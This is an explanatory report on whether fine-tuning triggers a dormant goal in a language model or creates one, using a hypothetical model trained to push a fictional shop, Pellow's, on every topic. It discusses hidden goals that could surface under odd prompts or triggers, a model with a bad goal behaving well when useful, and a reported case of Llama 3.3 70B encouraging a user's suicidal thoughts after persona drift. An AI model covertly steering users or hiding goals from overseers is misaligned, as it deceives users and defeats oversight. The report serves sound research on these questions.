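# Dormant Goals versus Absent Goals in Fine-Tuned Language Models

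## What does it mean to ask whether a model already had a goal?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these programs in stages to make chat assistants, and a small amount of extra training at the end can change how an assistant behaves across many topics. Sometimes the assistant then seems to pursue a goal. The model may already have had that goal, and the extra training only made it show in the model's behaviour. Or the model may have had no such goal but been easy to give one to. Both explanations can fit the same behaviour before and after the extra training, so it is hard to tell which is right.

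In a hypothetical example, a company takes an ordinary chat model and trains it further on 100 conversations. In each one, a user asks about something such as a stained carpet, a birthday or a dripping tap, and the assistant's reply eventually recommends Pellow's, a fictional household-goods shop. After this training, the model steers users towards Pellow's on every topic, including many that never came up in the 100 conversations. When a user asks about the causes of the First World War, for instance, the model gives a decent answer and then recommends an atlas from Pellow's.

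One reading is that the model had a dormant goal. Its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) already contained a structure that could direct it towards winning customers for Pellow's, or perhaps for whichever shop is at hand, but the structure did not guide its behaviour until the 100 conversations activated it. If Pellow's opened last month, earlier training cannot have supplied a goal about Pellow's in particular. Any dormant goal must then have been the more general one, and the new conversations must at least have added the name.

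Another reading is that the model did not yet have the goal, only a disposition to acquire it under further training. The model could already write a recommendation and had plenty of information about shops and salespeople, so 100 conversations were enough to build the goal.

The deflationary reading is that the model has no goal even now, and nothing in it is directed at getting anyone to buy anything. On this reading, it just tends to end its replies with a mention of Pellow's, much as some people end their sentences with "you know".

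The dormancy and readiness readings agree that the model now has a goal, but disagree about whether it had that goal before fine-tuning. The habit reading denies that the model has the goal even now. If the model turned out to pursue sales with great ingenuity, that would refute the habit reading but would not help decide between dormancy and readiness.

### Pre-training, post-training and fine-tuning

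In pre-training, a developer has the network predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting well is demanding. A network needs something like the method of multiplication to continue a worked multiplication, and some model of what each character wants to continue a story about two colleagues competing for the same job. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues documents and is only a rudimentary assistant. To turn it into a proper assistant, the developer then post-trains it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting the network until the assistant's replies come closer to what the developer prefers.

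The arithmetic is much the same in every phase. For a batch of examples, the training software computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what the trainer is after. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. A gradient step moves all the weights slightly the other way:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

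Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for a small step size. Fine-tuning means taking more such steps on a chosen, usually much smaller, set of examples. If the company shows its model ten conversations at a time and goes through the set three times, fine-tuning takes thirty steps. The formula does not distinguish a step that releases something already in the model from one that builds something new. The loss falls as the Pellow's replies become more probable, regardless of which change in the weights causes this.

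Fine-tuning can be light in another way too. Hu and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer of the network multiplies its input x by a large weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes

y = Wx + BAx

with A and B two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with a rank of 8, A and B together hold 65,536, or one 256th as many. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. In the usual set-up, which *BaLoRA* (2026) states compactly, B starts at zero, so the adapter contributes nothing until training begins, and afterwards the developer can add BA into W for good. It is tempting to think that so small an addition could not contain a goal and must have found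 one in place. Whether that inference works depends on how much information a goal takes to specify, given everything the model already contains.

Something a little like the Pellow's case happens in real models. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and found that, for 26 kinds, the brand the models named most often differed from the one they recommended most often. For running shoes, they named Nike but recommended Brooks. The leaning was already visible in one base model, which continued a sentence of advice about a good web browser with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, but most often completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers moved three open models 11 to 24 percentage points further towards the recommended brands. Yet when Parikh searched 260,000 such pairs for one model,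 he found only three preferred answers that gave the recommended brand.

So a trainer can shift what a model recommends with almost no examples of the recommendation, and part of what produces the shift was already in the model. This fits dormancy and readiness equally well. It also falls short of a goal, since a model can lean towards Firefox without doing anything to get people to use it. Parikh suspects that part of the preference came from outside the model, from the AI judges that decided which answers counted as better.

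### Looking inside a model

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use, they vary with the text, and at each layer they form a long list, or vector. Researchers have found that many properties of the text, or of the reply the model is writing, correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. The standard way to find such a direction is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of texts and subtract one average from the other. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. For each model, they subtracted the average over the characters from the average for its ordinary assistant manner. The resulting direction tracks how assistant-like the model is at a given moment.

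Once a researcher has a direction v (scaled to length one), they can steer with it or ablate it. Steering adds a multiple of v to the activations h, giving h + αv. Ablation removes the component of h along v, giving h − (h·v)v. Neither changes the weights. In the Pellow's case, one could ablate a "recommend this shop" direction and see whether the recommendations stop, or steer the original model along it and see whether they start. *VSPO* (2026), a paper on training with steering vectors, cautions that the effects depend heavily on how the researcher builds the vector, which layer they apply it to and how strongly, and that one vector may move several traits at once.

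A sparse autoencoder finds many directions at once. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of "features", which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate them. In Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a 24-hour public demonstration in 2024, engineers amplified a single feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in reply to most queries. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. This behavior closely resembles that of the Pellow's model, but amplifying an existing concept of the bridge is enough to explain it, without supposing that the model had a dormant goal of promoting the bridge.

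Marks and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a base model typically still work on its post-trained version, so one can look for a feature like this one both before and after post-training. Finding it in the base model shows that the model could already represent the concept, but does not show whether it had a goal directed at it.

The same gap exists for personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. A base model can simulate many personas, and Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly refines one, the Assistant. They hold that it makes sense to ascribe goals to a character in a story a model writes, but that ascribing them to the model itself is more fraught. A base model can write a pushy salesman, but a dormant goal would also require a structure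 that, once released, would direct the model's own behaviour.

### A working definition of a goal

From here on, "goal" means a state of a model that guides varied behaviour towards an outcome, leads the model to try other means when the old ones fail, and carries over to new settings. A model can have a goal in this sense without consciousness or felt desire. The state can be a single direction or spread across the network, and it can have any origin, so the definition doesn't settle the dispute for either side.

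The middle clause of the definition is an old idea. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings. If a card covers a magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it. Romeo's end is fixed and he can change his path to reach it, whereas the filings' path is fixed. The rest of the definition owes more to Abel and Ho (2026). *The syntax and semantics of goals* describes the capacity of goals to combine with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. For example, a runner whose goal is to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching helps.

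The boundary is not sharp. James also describes frogs with a spinal cord but no brain that wipe acid off a knee with the foot on that side, and often switch to the other foot if the experimenter cuts the first one off. This is at most a very modest case of finding a new means, so it seems best to treat having a goal as a matter of degree. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, denying that goal-directedness is an objective measure and arguing that it reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. Even so, some descriptions predict a system's behavior much better than others, and the tests below rely only on that difference.

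### Telling a goal from a habit

We can learn little from how often the model recommends Pellow's. The AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen has argued that fine-tuning can get a very capable model, whatever its values, to output almost any chosen sequence of words without giving it the aim those words express. For example, training a model to say that it would never endanger humanity would not make it safe. Larsen compares this to making a pupil write "I will do X" a hundred times, which usually changes nothing, unlike an upbringing that presses the same values on a child for years. The 100 conversations might be like the pupil's lines, changing what the model says but not what it aims to do.

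Experimenters can mistake a change in what a model says for a change in its goal. *A post mortem for my goal crystallisation project* describes a team that fine-tuned a model against an existing goal, saw its behaviour shift as if the goal had changed, and then worked out that they had only trained it to say so. But narrow training does sometimes have broad effects. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on narrow bad examples produces broad bad behaviour. Larsen's point is a reason not to infer a goal from a model's statement of it, but it does not show that the goal is absent.

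Better evidence comes from changing the circumstances so that a goal and a habit would lead to different replies.

| What changes | A goal of winning custom for Pellow's predicts | A habit of output predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A filter deletes the shop's name, and the prompt mentions the filter | A description of the shop, or its address | The name, as before |
| The user avoids whatever an assistant recommends | Silence about Pellow's, or praise for a rival | The usual recommendation |
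| Pellow's has a new name | The new name | The old name |
| Pellow's has closed for good | No more recommendations | More recommendations |
| The model orders office supplies, with no user to talk to | Orders from Pellow's, even at a worse price | Orders on ordinary grounds |

The closed shop is the nearest equivalent of a classic animal experiment. *Investigating habits*, a review of that work, describes how animals learned to press a lever for a reward, which the experimenter then paired with a drug that causes nausea. When later tested without any reward, animals with moderate training pressed less, which showed that their pressing had depended on the reward's value. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, set out a version for language-model agents, which involves training the agent with rewards, making the outcome worthless, and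 testing without feedback so that the agent learns nothing from the test itself. The Pellow's model learned from examples and had no reward to devalue, so closing the shop is used instead.

The closed-shop test is a weak stand-in for devaluation when used alone, because a model with a mere habit might stop recommending the shop if post-training had made it accurate. The test can also mistake a goal for a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) shows that goal-directed actions look like habits when an experimenter fails to make the outcome properly worthless. Similarly, a model with a goal would look habitual if it gave little weight to one line about the closure. The contrary user and the office order are better tests, since accuracy alone would not produce the behaviour that the goal predicts.

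A model may also fail because it lacks skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures how far a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. Here that would mean first instructing an untouched copy of the model to promote Pellow's by any means and seeing what it can do. A capable copy would probably pass every row of the table, and under the working definition it would have the goal for as long as the instruction stood. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish such states, which vanish in a new conversation, from lasting states in the weights, and the dispute about Pellow's concerns the lasting ones.

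Tests on real models are likely to give mixed results. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model move through small grid mazes to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the maze made no significant difference, and when a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. When the door was removed and the key was useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The model was pursuing a goal, but it was also drawn to an object that served no goal. Arghal and colleagues conclude that researchers should examine internal representations as well as behaviour, partly because a system with a bad goal could behave well whenever that was useful to it.

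One could also ask the model. In *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals*, Betley and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices, without describing the pattern in the data, and the models could then describe themselves as taking risky options. Such a self-description is better evidence than a slogan the model was trained to repeat. But a report of "I recommend Pellow's" would be equally true whether the recommendations came from a goal or a habit.

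### Why the answer matters

If the goal was dormant, an odd prompt or a long conversation might bring it out without any further training, and a developer who had tested the model only in ordinary use would have had no warning. A model's character can change greatly even when its weights stay fixed. Lu and colleagues found that emotionally charged conversations pull models away from their assistant persona, and in one simulated case Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Such drift is not evidence of a dormant goal, but it does show that a model's default behavior doesn't guarantee how it will behave an hour into a conversation.

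A mere readiness to acquire a goal is safe until some training acts on it, so the precautions concern who may fine-tune the model and on what data. Earlier training can also change what a model is ready to learn. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. The same 100 conversations might therefore give one model the goal of promoting Pellow's and another only a verbal tic.

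## How does having a goal differ from being ready to acquire one?

Philosophers have long asked a similar question about people's beliefs. A person holds many beliefs that she doesn't think about for months, and if asked, she would also say she believes many things she has never considered. The epistemologist Robert Audi argued in a 1994 paper, *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*, that these are different conditions and that other philosophers had conflated them.

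Someone who learned at school that there are eight planets has what Audi calls a dispositional belief. It stays in her memory while she thinks of other things, and a question about planets brings it back to mind. If she is asked whether there are fewer than 312 planets, she will say yes just as quickly and confidently, but she probably didn't have that answer in memory. She works it out when asked, and until then, on Audi's account, she had only a disposition to believe it.

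The example adapts one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), which also describes a more generous view, on which she already implicitly believed that there are fewer than 312 planets because she could quickly derive it from something she had stored. But quickness comes in degrees, so this view doesn't sharply separate what she implicitly believes from what she could merely work out. Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, argues that philosophers have misapplied the distinction between active and dispositional belief, and so credit people with too many beliefs. We could easily do the same with models by crediting them with every goal they could quickly acquire.

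Audi also supplies two terms, which Byerly (2012) explains with a fragile glass in *Faith as an Epistemic Disposition*. A disposition's realization conditions are the circumstances in which it shows itself, such as pressure on the glass. Its constitutive manifestations are what happens in those circumstances, such as the glass shattering. For a goal, the realization conditions are opportunities to advance it, and the manifestations are attempts to do so. For readiness to acquire a goal, the realization condition is further training, and the manifestation is the goal.

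Byerly uses these terms to argue that religious faith is a disposition to form religious beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. If faith were the beliefs, someone who said that she believed because she had faith would be saying that she believed because she believed. Similarly, saying that a model picked up a goal quickly because it was ready to explains only a little, but it would explain nothing if being ready to acquire the goal counted as already having it.

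The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a train passenger who has woken from a nap but not yet opened his eyes. He has no beliefs about the landscape, but he will form some as soon as he looks. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, notes that philosophers who treat beliefs as sets of dispositions handle such cases by excluding any disposition that works by taking in new information through the senses. In the Pellow's example, fine-tuning is like opening one's eyes in at least this respect, because the 100 conversations contain information the model could not have had, that a shop of that name exists and that the assistant recommends it.

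Even in people, retrieving a belief and forming one are less distinct than the planets example makes them seem. Frise reviews psychological research showing that memory drops some information before storing it, alters what is stored, and adds details during recall, partly in response to how a question is worded. He says memory is more like a factory than a storehouse. If believing something requires a matching representation in the head, he argues, people have no stored beliefs, only dispositions to form them. So the claim that a model has a dormant goal has to be that whatever would direct its behavior is already in the network, in whatever form. It would be a mistake to picture the goal as a sentence about Pellow's written somewhere in the network.

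A pattern in behaviour is not enough to show that a system has a goal. The encyclopedia describes a chess program that nearly always tries to bring its queen out early, although its programmers wrote no such rule and the program could not quickly derive one from the rules it has. The pattern emerges from many other strategies working together. To test for a goal under the working definition, one would have to block the queen's usual route and see whether the program looked for another way out. If it just played the next move that its other strategies favoured, bringing the queen out early would be a by-product of those strategies.

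Lecture slides from Sorbonne Université go further and deny that the contrast between stored and derivable beliefs applies to language models, because every output comes from the same undifferentiated set of parameters. If that is right, some questions about dormant goals may have no answer. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the shared parameters. A hard disk also holds everything in one long run of ones and zeros, and there is still a fact about which files are on it.

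### Desires that wait

Desires seem to divide in the same way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, Ben wants new skates for two or three months, but for most of that time the desire has no effect on him. Philosophers call this a standing desire, and call a desire occurrent while it plays some part in a person's thoughts, feelings or actions. Some philosophers think that only occurrent desires are real and that a standing desire is just a disposition to generate them. If they are right, this is a problem for the dormancy reading, because an inactive goal would be only a disposition to produce a goal.

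The usual reply is that standing desires explain things. Nora notices a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's counter because she already wants to know what tea is available to her. According to the encyclopedia, it is truer to ordinary thinking to say that the ground of her disposition (whatever in her brain gives rise to it) is the desire than to say that the ground alone explains why she notices the tin. That seems right for Nora, but it does not follow that every such ground is a desire. Something in a child's brain enables her to acquire a taste for tea later in life, but she does not want tea yet.

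Ben's desire also differs from a dormant goal in that it becomes active when he passes a sports shop. Before its fine-tuning, the Pellow's model had plenty of equivalent occasions, when users asked it where to buy carpet cleaner, but it gave them ordinary answers. So anyone who thinks the model already had the goal has to explain why it stayed inactive.

A competing disposition might keep a goal dormant. Ashwell (2009) argues in *Desires and Dispositions* that one thing can have conflicting dispositions, as when someone wants coffee for the taste but also wants to avoid it so she can sleep. Similarly, a model could be disposed to favour a shop but more strongly disposed to give impartial advice. Weakening the second disposition would then be enough to bring out the first.

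Other philosophers would explain wanting without appealing to a stored item. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, holds that to want something is to match, closely enough and other things being equal, a characteristic pattern of dispositions to act, feel and think. Internal structure matters only because it supports the pattern. On this view, the model before fine-tuning did not want to promote Pellow's, unless it had the pattern and something was interfering with it. Defenders of dormancy can still argue that this was the case, but they again have to identify the interference.

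### Dispositions to acquire dispositions

The metaphysician Barbara Vetter has a precise way to describe readiness. Vetter (2010), in *Potentiality and Possibility*, observes that she cannot play the violin and neither can her desk, but that she, unlike the desk, can learn to. She has a potentiality to acquire a potentiality, which she calls an iterated potentiality and defines in steps. For any object x and state of affairs p:

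- A one-step potentiality for p is the ordinary kind, where p is something that x can already manifest.
- A potentiality of n + 1 steps is x's potentiality for something to have one of n steps.

There can be any number of steps. The word "something" allows the later potentiality to belong to a different object, as when a violin teacher gives a pupil the ability to play.

*Extended Dispositionalism and Determinism* (Werner, 2022) gives an example closer to fine-tuning. Anna cannot lift 100 lb, but she could acquire the ability by working out. Werner says it is possible for her to lift the weight because she has a disposition to acquire the disposition to do so. Working out would create the ability rather than reveal it. On the readiness reading, Pellow's model was similarly disposed to acquire the goal, and the 100 conversations led it to do so.

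The model could already write an excellent advertisement for Pellow's if someone asked for one, so in ability it was like Anna after her training. This doesn't settle whether it was also like her in motive. Counting the steps to recommending Pellow's therefore gives a different answer from counting the steps to having the goal of winning customers for Pellow's, and only the second count is relevant to whether the goal was dormant.

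Potentialities are also easy to have. Wildman explains in *Potential problems?* that, on Vetter's later account, a delicate vase and the Golden Gate Bridge both have the potential to break, but the vase has it to a much higher degree, and only the vase has enough of it to be called fragile in the ordinary sense. Similarly, a large network could probably acquire almost any goal a developer can describe, given enough of the right training. Calling a network ready for a particular goal is therefore not very informative unless we also specify how ready it is.

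It is hard to say what these degrees consist in. One proposal is to measure the degree of a potentiality by the share of possible situations in which the thing shows it. Wildman objects with an example of two snakes. Asmodeus, a king cobra, kills half the humans she bites, while Basil, a cobra that is part machine, kills 45%. But Basil could not exist without human engineers, so every possible situation that contains him also contains people, whereas many that contain Asmodeus have nobody to bite. The proposal therefore ranks Basil as more dangerous to humans. A researcher who scored a model's readiness by the share of all possible fine-tuning runs that produce the goal would have a similar problem, because the score would depend heavily on which runs she included.

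Vetter traces the notion of potentiality to Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, but Aristotle's *On the Soul* (II.5) is closer to the present question. Aristotle says there that we can call someone a knower in more than one sense. A person who has never studied grammar is a knower in the sense that humans can learn it. Someone who has studied grammar is a knower in the sense that she can use her knowledge whenever she wishes, provided nothing external prevents her. Both are potential knowers compared with a person who is using her knowledge now, but the first has to be changed by teaching, while the second only has to start using what she has learned. Aristotle adds that a boy and a grown man can both be called potential generals, but in different senses.

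On the dormancy reading, the model already has the goal, but something prevents it from acting on it. The readiness reading is that the model doesn't have the goal yet, though it may be able to acquire it with little training. Acquiring a goal quickly doesn't mean the model had it all along, just as a gifted beginner who learns some grammar in an afternoon didn't already know it that morning.

### The dispute over innate ideas

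Seventeenth-century philosophers ran into the same difficulty when they disagreed about whether people are born with certain ideas, such as the idea of God. Newborn babies show no sign of having such ideas. René Descartes replied, in his *Comments on a Certain Broadsheet* (1648), that he had never meant that babies had them. He said that ideas are innate in the way that gout is innate in some families, whose babies are born with a tendency to contract gout but do not suffer from it in the womb.

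John Locke attacked this sort of defence in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). If "innate" means that the mind is aware of certain ideas from birth, the claim is false, because babies have no such awareness. If it means only that the mind has the capacity to learn certain truths, then every truth that anyone ever learns is innate, because people can learn only what they have the capacity to learn. The claim is then true, but it no longer distinguishes innate ideas from any others.

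The same objection applies to a careless argument for dormancy, which says that the goal of promoting Pellow's must have been in the model because fine-tuning brought it out. With a different 100 conversations, the company could presumably have produced a model that promotes Pellow's main rival, or one that warns customers away from both. By the same argument, the original model had all of these goals at once. In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan makes a related complaint about theories that tie desires to dispositions to act. If the triggering conditions are too broad, it will always make sense to say that someone with a desire has the disposition. Counting training as a trigger makes those conditions very broad.

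Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Locke in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, finished around 1704 but not published until 1765. He asks the reader to imagine a block of marble. If the block is uniform, a sculptor can carve Hercules from it as easily as anything else, and Hercules is in the marble only in the empty sense that Locke ridiculed. But if the block has veins that mark out the shape of Hercules, it is more determined towards that shape, and Hercules is in a way innate in it. The sculptor must still work to expose the veins.

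This is a good reply to Locke because it turns an empty claim into one that could be false. A block of marble may or may not have veins that favour one figure over another. To test the shop case, one would fine-tune separate copies of the model towards different goals, using matched sets of conversations, and see whether some goals take hold much more readily than others. If the model learned to promote shops far more easily than public libraries, for example, it would have something like a vein favouring that goal.

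Leibniz says that the veins in a block of marble can make it more determined towards the figure of Hercules, but that work is still needed to bring the figure out. In the terms used here, the block has a strong and specific readiness to become the statue. The analogy would support dormancy only if carving removed loose stone from around a finished figure, and the ease of the carving doesn't show whether it did.

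Stephen Stich, a philosopher of mind, returned to Descartes' comparison in his introduction to the collection *Innate Ideas* (1975). On his analysis, a person has a disease innately if it has been true since the beginning of her life that she would show its symptoms at the appropriate age in the normal course of events. If she would become ill only in special circumstances, she has an innate susceptibility rather than the disease itself. By that standard, the Pellow's model had at most a susceptibility, because it would never have promoted the shop in normal use.

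When Stich applies the analysis to beliefs, it counts too many of them as innate. Everyone normally comes to believe that night follows day, but they learn it by watching. So he also considers an input-output model, on which experience merely triggers a belief if the belief contains more than the experience supplied. In Plato's *Meno*, for example, Socrates leads an uneducated slave boy to a geometrical result by asking questions.

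The input-output model only partly explains the shop recommendations. The 100 conversations supply the shop's name, examples of recommending it and a few household topics. They contain nothing about atlases or the First World War, so something in the language model must account for the spread to those subjects. It could be a goal that was already there and lacked only a shop to promote. It could equally be a general tendency to extend any pattern in the training data, in which case a habit of mentioning the weather would spread just as widely. An easy test would be to fine-tune a copy on 100 conversations that end with a remark about the weather.

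### Masks and finks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the simple conditional analysis, which says that an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. On this analysis, a fragile glass is one that would break if someone struck it. The analysis has counterexamples, and each one also shows a way to misread a fine-tuning experiment.

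The best-known counterexample is the philosopher C. B. Martin's electro-fink. Martin imagines a dead wire, which cannot conduct electricity, connected to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Anyone who tests the wire finds that it conducts, so the simple analysis counts it as live all along, even though it was dead until the test triggered the device.

| Case | Was the disposition there before the test? | Result of the test | Equivalent for Pellow's |
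|---|---|---|---|
| Mask: a fragile glass in packing material | Yes | The glass does not break when struck | The model has the goal, but a stronger tendency to give impartial advice keeps it from showing |
| Fink: a dead wire with Martin's device | No | The wire conducts when touched | Fine-tuning meant to reveal the goal creates it |
| Reverse-cycle fink: a live wire with a device that makes it dead | Yes | The wire does not conduct when touched | Fine-tuning meant to reveal the goal destroys it |
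| Mimic: a styrofoam dish near someone who hates the sound of styrofoam and tears it up | No | The dish breaks when struck | A hidden instruction from the company makes the model recommend the shop |

A model's goal could be dormant because something masks it, that is, stops it from affecting what the model does. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans*, describes a planet whose inhabitants have invented ways to stop sugar dissolving in water, from membranes that close around a sugar cube to beams that knock stray molecules back into place. The sugar there is still soluble even though it never dissolves, because dispositions show themselves only when other things are equal. Similarly, a model could have the goal of promoting a shop and go through millions of conversations without doing so. But a visitor to the planet could find the membranes and beams and switch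 them off. If nobody can identify anything masking the model's goal, its long record of neutral advice is good evidence that it doesn't have the goal.

Fine-tuning a model to test for a goal is like testing a wire connected to an electro-fink, a device that makes a dead wire live when someone tests it. Fine-tuning changes a model until it behaves as the trainer wants, so new behaviour after training is expected whether or not the goal was already there. Reverse-cycle finks, which make a live wire dead when someone tests it, are easier to overlook. If an experimenter fine-tunes a model in the hope of releasing a goal and sees nothing, the training may have overwritten that goal.

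The philosopher David Lewis amended the simple analysis in 1997 to deal with finks. On his version, an object x is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if

x has an intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and x kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause x to do M.

In Lewis's analysis, B is an intrinsic property, meaning one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. In a live wire, B might be the free electrons. The dead wire has no such property until the device acts, so the analysis correctly counts it as dead. This report calls B the categorical basis. In a language model, it is the weights or some part of them.

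Some philosophers, including Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, think Lewis gave up the simple analysis too soon and that we should describe the cases differently. In their view, the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, though it is disposed to break when struck without the packing. By the same logic, the wire connected to the electro-fink is live. Lewis argued that an exact duplicate of the wire with no device attached is plainly dead, so on their view whether a wire is live would depend on what is next to it.

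The duplicate wire is a thought experiment, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them exactly. The copy that nobody fine-tunes keeps giving neutral advice about carpets. On the rival view, a model would have the goal of promoting Pellow's whenever a suitable training program was ready to run on it, and would lose the goal when someone deleted the program. That is a bad result if we want to know what the model itself was like, so Lewis's version is the better guide here.

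### Trigger or change?

Lewis's condition suggests that fine-tuning triggers, or elicits, a goal if the structure that directs the model's behaviour afterwards was already in the weights with the same target, and the training only let it take effect. Under this criterion, fine-tuning creates, or teaches, a goal if it built that structure or gave it a new target.

Fine-tuning always changes some weights, so a change in the weights doesn't show whether a model has acquired a goal or already had one. That depends on whether the changed weights belong to the basis of the goal or to something that was holding the goal back. Suppose Pellow's previous software supplier had trained the model to promote the shop, and a later round of training had taught it to keep its recommendations neutral without removing what the supplier had built. If the 100 conversations undid only the later round, they triggered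 a dormant goal. Suppose instead that the model had only general knowledge of shops and persuasion, and the conversations combined this knowledge into something that steers its replies towards sales. Then the conversations created the goal, even if they did so quickly.

Neither explanation quite fits a shop that opened last month. The model could have had a dormant general goal of winning customers for whichever shop it is working for, but not a dormant goal about this particular shop. By the criterion, training triggered the general goal and taught the specific one. This result is acceptable as long as nobody reports only that training triggered a dormant goal.

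The distinction is harder to apply when only one weight changes. Part of the network might work out which reply would bring Pellow's the most sales, while a single weight, set to zero, multiplies that part's output before it can affect what the model writes. Changing the weight to one makes the model promote the shop persistently. The part that selects replies for their effect on sales is unchanged, so it is more natural to say that someone switched it on. A literal reader of Lewis might still say that the model has lost its old B and gained a new disposition, because its weights are different.

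Even a very small change can give a model a new goal rather than trigger a dormant one. If a thermostat is set to 25 degrees but unplugged from the boiler, plugging it back in releases a target it already had. If it is connected and set to 15 degrees, turning the dial to 25 also changes just one number, but nobody would say that a target of 25 had been dormant in it. A network could have a similar dial, with one part that finds the reply that best serves someone's interests and one number that determines whether those interests are the user's or the shop's. Changing that number would give the model a new goal, which it would pursue using machinery that had always served a different one.

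So one has to know what the structure did before the change. Ordinary training would rarely produce a structure that calculates Pellow's sales without affecting the output, because it would not lower the loss. If one exists, it probably had a use once, as in the story about the supplier, or still has one elsewhere, such as writing dialogue for a fictional salesman. In the salesman case, the structure already directs a character's behaviour, and fine-tuning would connect it to the assistant. The salesman's aim existed before that connection but did not guide the model's own conduct. Whether to call the connection a trigger depends on how far the old structure still directs the behaviour.

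Prompts raise the opposite problem, because they leave the weights unchanged. Suppose that a few words at the start of a conversation make the original model promote Pellow's, and that it passes all the tests for a goal while the conversation lasts. Its B has not changed, so by Lewis's condition it was disposed all along to behave like this in response to those words. But if the words were "promote Pellow's by any means you can", the model's existing disposition was to follow instructions, and the prompt supplied the target. Calling the goal dormant on that evidence would invite Locke's objection again, since an obedient model would then have a dormant version of every goal that anyone could put into words.

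If the words were instead a meaningless string or a date, they would carry no information about shops. The direction of the resulting behaviour would then have to come from the weights, which would be strong evidence of a goal with a trigger. Most real prompts fall somewhere in between. For example, "You are a salesman" names no shop but supplies a character whose job is to sell.

The criterion therefore needs a second clause requiring that a trigger not supply the target. Suppose the company pasted its 100 conversations into the prompt instead of training on them, and the model then promoted Pellow's on every topic. Its weights would not have changed, but it would still have learned whom to promote from the conversations.

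## Does the superficial alignment hypothesis imply that goals are learned in pre-training?

A goal counts as dormant only if the structure that directs it was in the weights before fine-tuning. The superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), seems to make this the normal case. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a page like an encyclopedia, an angry forum post or a patient tutor, and on this view post-training mostly makes it write consistently like the tutor.

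The superficial alignment hypothesis, on which post-training adds little, does not by itself imply that an assistant's goals come from pre-training. The hypothesis is about knowledge, abilities and format, and a goal is none of these. Extending it to goals requires a further premise, which few people have defended. But a good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis, and some of it comes close to being about motives.

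### Little data, few parameters, or only a prompt

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if later training mostly teaches style, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and responses, taking 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and writing most of the rest themselves. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model, 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. Although the 1,000 examples contained no dialogues, the model could hold a conversation, and adding 30 dialogues made it much better at this.

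Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Thirteen examples could hardly have taught it which requests are dangerous, so it must have known most of that already. But Zhou and colleagues found that it was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the user's bad intent was implicit. This would make sense if the model had only learned how assistants answer openly malicious requests, since a model trying to prevent harm would have reason to look for hidden intent. The model may also have looked for it and missed it, so the result is only weak evidence that the model had learned how to refuse without learning the aim of preventing harm.

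Another argument for the hypothesis is that fine-tuning works even when it changes very few parameters, as with LoRA. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a safety-specific offshoot of the hypothesis, according to which the gains from safety training come from small reorientations of the directions along which a model decides. This claim is closer to being about motive than claims about style are. Still, a small reorientation could first connect a model's existing judgement that a request is harmful to a refusal, in which case safety training would have created the tendency to act on that judgement.

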